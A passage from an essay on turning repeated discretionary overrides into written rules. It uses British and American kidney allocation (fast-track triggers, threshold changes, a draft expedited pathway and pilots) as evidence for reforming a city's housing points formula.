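The city should write down the triggers for an inquiry in advance, so that nobody has to decide whether a powerful colleague deserves one. But a reviewer who knows the limits can stay just below them, so random checks have to continue even when every figure looks normal. When a trigger is reached, someone should read the files, and any penalty should depend on what they find.

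### Turning repeated overrides into rules

If reviewers keep granting overrides on the same ground, the rule probably leaves out something important. Suppose 30 of the 92 corrections under the city's most protected design concern families whose disabled child needs a separate bedroom. That design corrects 46% of all errors, so there are probably about 65 errors of this kind. Adding this need to the points formula would fix all of them, including those affecting families who never appealed, and would remove one exception that reviewers could sell.

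But frequent overrides may also reflect abuse, and changing the formula to match them would make that abuse official. Before changing the formula, the city should have outsiders decide a sample of the cases again. Because the supply of homes is fixed, it should then run the previous year's applications through the new formula to see which households would have lost a home. Someone other than the reviewers should approve the change, and it should apply only to future cases. People will lobby harder for a rule that favours their group for years than for a single exception.

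Kidneys that many hospitals refuse are the best-documented case of this problem. In the United States, procurement staff often handled them through open offers, while Britain wrote an exception for them into its rules more than a decade ago.

### Britain's fast track for kidneys

A kidney deteriorates while it is outside the body, even on ice. The British scheme, which began in November 2012, moves a kidney from offers to named patients into a faster process among participating hospitals when one of several written triggers applies. NHS Blood and Transplant's *Kidney Fast Track Scheme* (2025) lists them:

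- Someone has judged the kidney untransplantable.
- Several hospitals have refused it because of the quality of the organ or donor.
- No hospital has accepted it after a set time on ice. The limit is three hours if the donor died after the heart stopped and six after brain death, or twelve after brain death if the kidney is part of a multi-organ offer.

Between March 2013 and March 2020, hospitals transplanted 1,492 kidneys through the scheme, 11% of all kidney-only transplants. Over five years, these kidneys lasted as well as those that went through the ordinary process. Fewer of their recipients were alive after five years (82%, compared with 86%), but the difference disappeared once the analysts allowed for the recipients' greater risks.

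These results suggest that the scheme doesn't save time by giving people bad organs. They don't show how many of the kidneys would otherwise have gone unused, and the analysts didn't compare recipients with patients who stayed on dialysis. Access is uneven because only 12 hospitals, about half of Britain's transplant centres, take part. The agency's advisers considered enrolling every centre, or making those that stay out justify it in writing every year.

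### What happened when Britain changed a trigger

An institution that writes an exception down can adjust it and measure the effect. In October 2022 Britain raised the number of refusals that trigger the fast track to seven, from five for kidneys donated after brain death and three for those donated after the heart had stopped. The kidney advisers had agreed beforehand how to measure success, including a 30% cut in the share of kidneys that hospitals transplanted through the fast track.

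NHS Blood and Transplant's *Revised Kidney Fast Track Scheme* (2024) reports that the fast-track share fell from 16% to 13%. But offering took longer, and staff reported at least three incidents in which the delay caused problems. In August 2023 the threshold went back down to five for kidney-only donors. Staff then reported no more such incidents, and the fast-track share fell to 12%. The total reduction was 25%, a little short of the target.

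Requiring seven refusals instead of five had achieved little. While the trigger stood at seven, hospitals accepted 1,696 kidneys for named patients, only 23 of them after five or more refusals. An institution can set any threshold of this kind the same way. If the sixth and seventh attempts under the ordinary rule almost never succeed, the exception can start after the fifth.

The change also moved some cases from one trigger to another. Among donors whose hearts had stopped, refusals triggered the fast track 82 fewer times than in the comparison period, but time on ice triggered it 53 more times. Collecting seven refusals takes longer than collecting three, so the time trigger will often be reached first even if staff aren't evading the new limit. There was no such shift among brain-dead donors. But someone who looked only at the refusals trigger would have overestimated the reform's effect.

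The records are also incomplete. For donation after brain death, the share of fast-track cases with no available reason rose from 6% to 22% over the three periods studied. Written triggers can't restrain anyone if staff don't record which one applied.

Britain also gives a few kidney patients priority case by case. Brown (2025) lists nine in the year to October, at least two of whom got priority because their waiting-time points were wrong. Five had previously donated a kidney. Since prior donation accounts for most of these cases and is easy to verify, it would be a natural addition to the points rule.

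### The draft American pathway

In May 2025 the American kidney committee voted 11 to 0 to seek public comment on a national pathway for kidneys that are hard to place. According to OPTN (2025), it would work as follows:

1. The procurement organisation first offers the kidney to priority groups, such as nearby children, nearby people who once donated a kidney and patients who are very hard to match. It must confirm each refusal.
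2. It may then start the pathway if the donor meets at least two of five criteria, or if the kidney has spent six hours on ice. The criteria are an age of 60 or over, more than five years of high blood pressure, more than five years of diabetes, death after the heart stopped, and scarring above a set level in both kidneys.
3. Software removes hospitals that have refused every kidney from at least 20 similar donors in the past year and transplanted none, if other hospitals used those kidneys. Hospitals could switch this filter off.
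4. All the remaining hospitals get one hour to reply. Silence counts as a refusal.
5. The kidney goes to the highest-ranked patient whose hospital said yes.

The pathway would shorten the search without giving anyone a favour to sell, because staff would no longer choose the hospital and the hospital would no longer choose which of its patients moved ahead of everyone else.

The choice of criteria had some support in the data. OPTN (2025) reports that 27.9% of recovered kidneys went unused in 2023. The share was 63.9% among kidneys from donors who met at least two of the criteria, and 78.8% among those from donors who met at least three. Requiring three would have identified kidneys likely to go unused more precisely, but it would have covered only 8.3% of donors, compared with 23.1% for requiring two.

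The committee also tested the draft against past transplants, a useful step before turning any override into a rule. About a third of all kidney transplants in 2024 would have met the conditions for starting the pathway, but among kidneys that staff had placed out of order, the share was only 48%. More than half of the existing overrides therefore fell outside the committee's own definition of a hard-to-place kidney. The pathway would also have been open to more kidneys than staff placed out of order that year. This breadth matters less than it would with open offers, because the ranking still determines which of the accepting hospitals gets the kidney.

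### Objections to the draft

HRSA (2025), the federal overseer, warned before public comment began that the pathway could become an unauditable way of departing from the list. Any kidney would qualify after six hours on ice, regardless of quality, and members of the network's data committee said the recorded times could be overwritten. Staff who wanted to use the pathway could wait until six hours had passed or misreport the time.

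The kidney committee replied that the system keeps a log of electronic offers and doesn't overwrite it. But the log can't show a phone call, so several members wanted to require electronic offers. One member, whose hospital gets 70% to 80% of its kidney transplants from open offers, disagreed. The coordinators who read electronic offers reject some kidneys that a surgeon would accept by phone, so a strict requirement might leave more kidneys unused.

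The surgeon's experience is a reason to require hospitals to route electronic offers to someone qualified to judge them. It is a weaker reason to keep phone offers, since a call to one surgeon excludes every other hospital that might have accepted. If calls are faster, the software could place the call and record the time, an option staff described to the committee.

HRSA also relayed a question about gaming. A hospital could mark every patient as willing to take a hard-to-place kidney, which would bring back the long list of refusals that the pathway was meant to avoid. The committee had left this to a review after the policy took effect, but HRSA wanted an assessment beforehand. Assessing the risk first makes more sense, because the committee could ask hospitals what they would do. HRSA directed it to do this research with surgeons and coordinators.

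In January 2026 the pathway was still a concept, according to OPTN. By April a working group had criteria for choosing the kidneys and a framework for monitoring compliance, but OPTN reported that several parts of the wider work were still in development or on hold. There are therefore no results yet from a national American pathway.

### Early results from written pathways

Some evidence comes from a single procurement organisation, Southwest Transplant Alliance, which revised its own pathway at the start of 2025. Under the revised pathway, it offers a kidney first to the hard-to-match patients at the top of the list, then to the ten hospitals in the region with the strongest record of accepting such kidneys, and then to the top ten nationally. Funk, Rigsby and Adams compared the first three months with all of 2024 in *Early Impact of a Revised Expedited Kidney Allocation Pathway on Placement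 Patterns*. Hospitals transplanted 49% of the kidneys that entered the pathway, up from 42%, even though the accepted kidneys came from older donors and had worse quality scores.

The median list position of the recipients fell from 385 to 95.5, which Funk and colleagues interpret as fairer placement. The drop could also mean that staff left the ordinary process earlier. Nationally, the first bypass also moved much closer to the top of the list as open offers spread, which is hard to call fairer. To distinguish these explanations, a reviewer would need to know how many willing patients ranked above each recipient.

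The rise from 42% to 49% is encouraging, but it comes from three months of data, with no comparison group and no reported significance test. An earlier national trial, which began in July 2019, found no improvement. It sped up offers of low-scoring kidneys to hospitals with a record of using them, but only after nearby hospitals had refused. Hospitals accepted kidneys from 16.4% of eligible donors, compared with 17.5% the year before, a difference that could be due to chance. The delay may explain the result, since a kidney that has spent many hours on ice is hard to place by any method.

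A written pathway also needs approval from whoever sets the rule. The Alliance's *Staying Compliant with OPTN Allocation Policy* (2025) reported that in August 2025 the network reminded procurement organisations that it had approved no exceptions for expedited placement. An organisation's own written policy, however sensible, did not release it from the ranked order. If it did, each of the 55 organisations could write a different rule, and patients' chances of a transplant would depend on where a donor died.

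The network still allowed trials. OPTN (2025) records a September 2025 recommendation to extend the provision for expedited-placement pilots to the end of 2026. Any pilot would need the board's approval, a time limit and a published protocol. OPTN's *Accelerated placement of hard-to-place kidneys* describes one such protocol, which had not yet been implemented. Up to five organisations would offer low-scoring kidneys before surgery to patients whose hospitals had already identified them as willing to accept one. The network would compare the share of kidneys used before and during the trial, and would stop the trial if fewer kidneys were transplanted or if more than expected failed early.

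A before-and-after comparison can still mislead if donors or hospitals change in the meantime. HRSA suggested a stronger test for simultaneous offers, in which several hospitals receive an offer at once and the organ goes to the highest-ranked patient whose hospital accepts. The network could make simultaneous offers for a random selection of organs of many kinds and use the ordinary process for the rest. The city could test a new points formula the same way, by using it in randomly chosen districts for a year and comparing the number of errors and successful appeals with those in the other districts.
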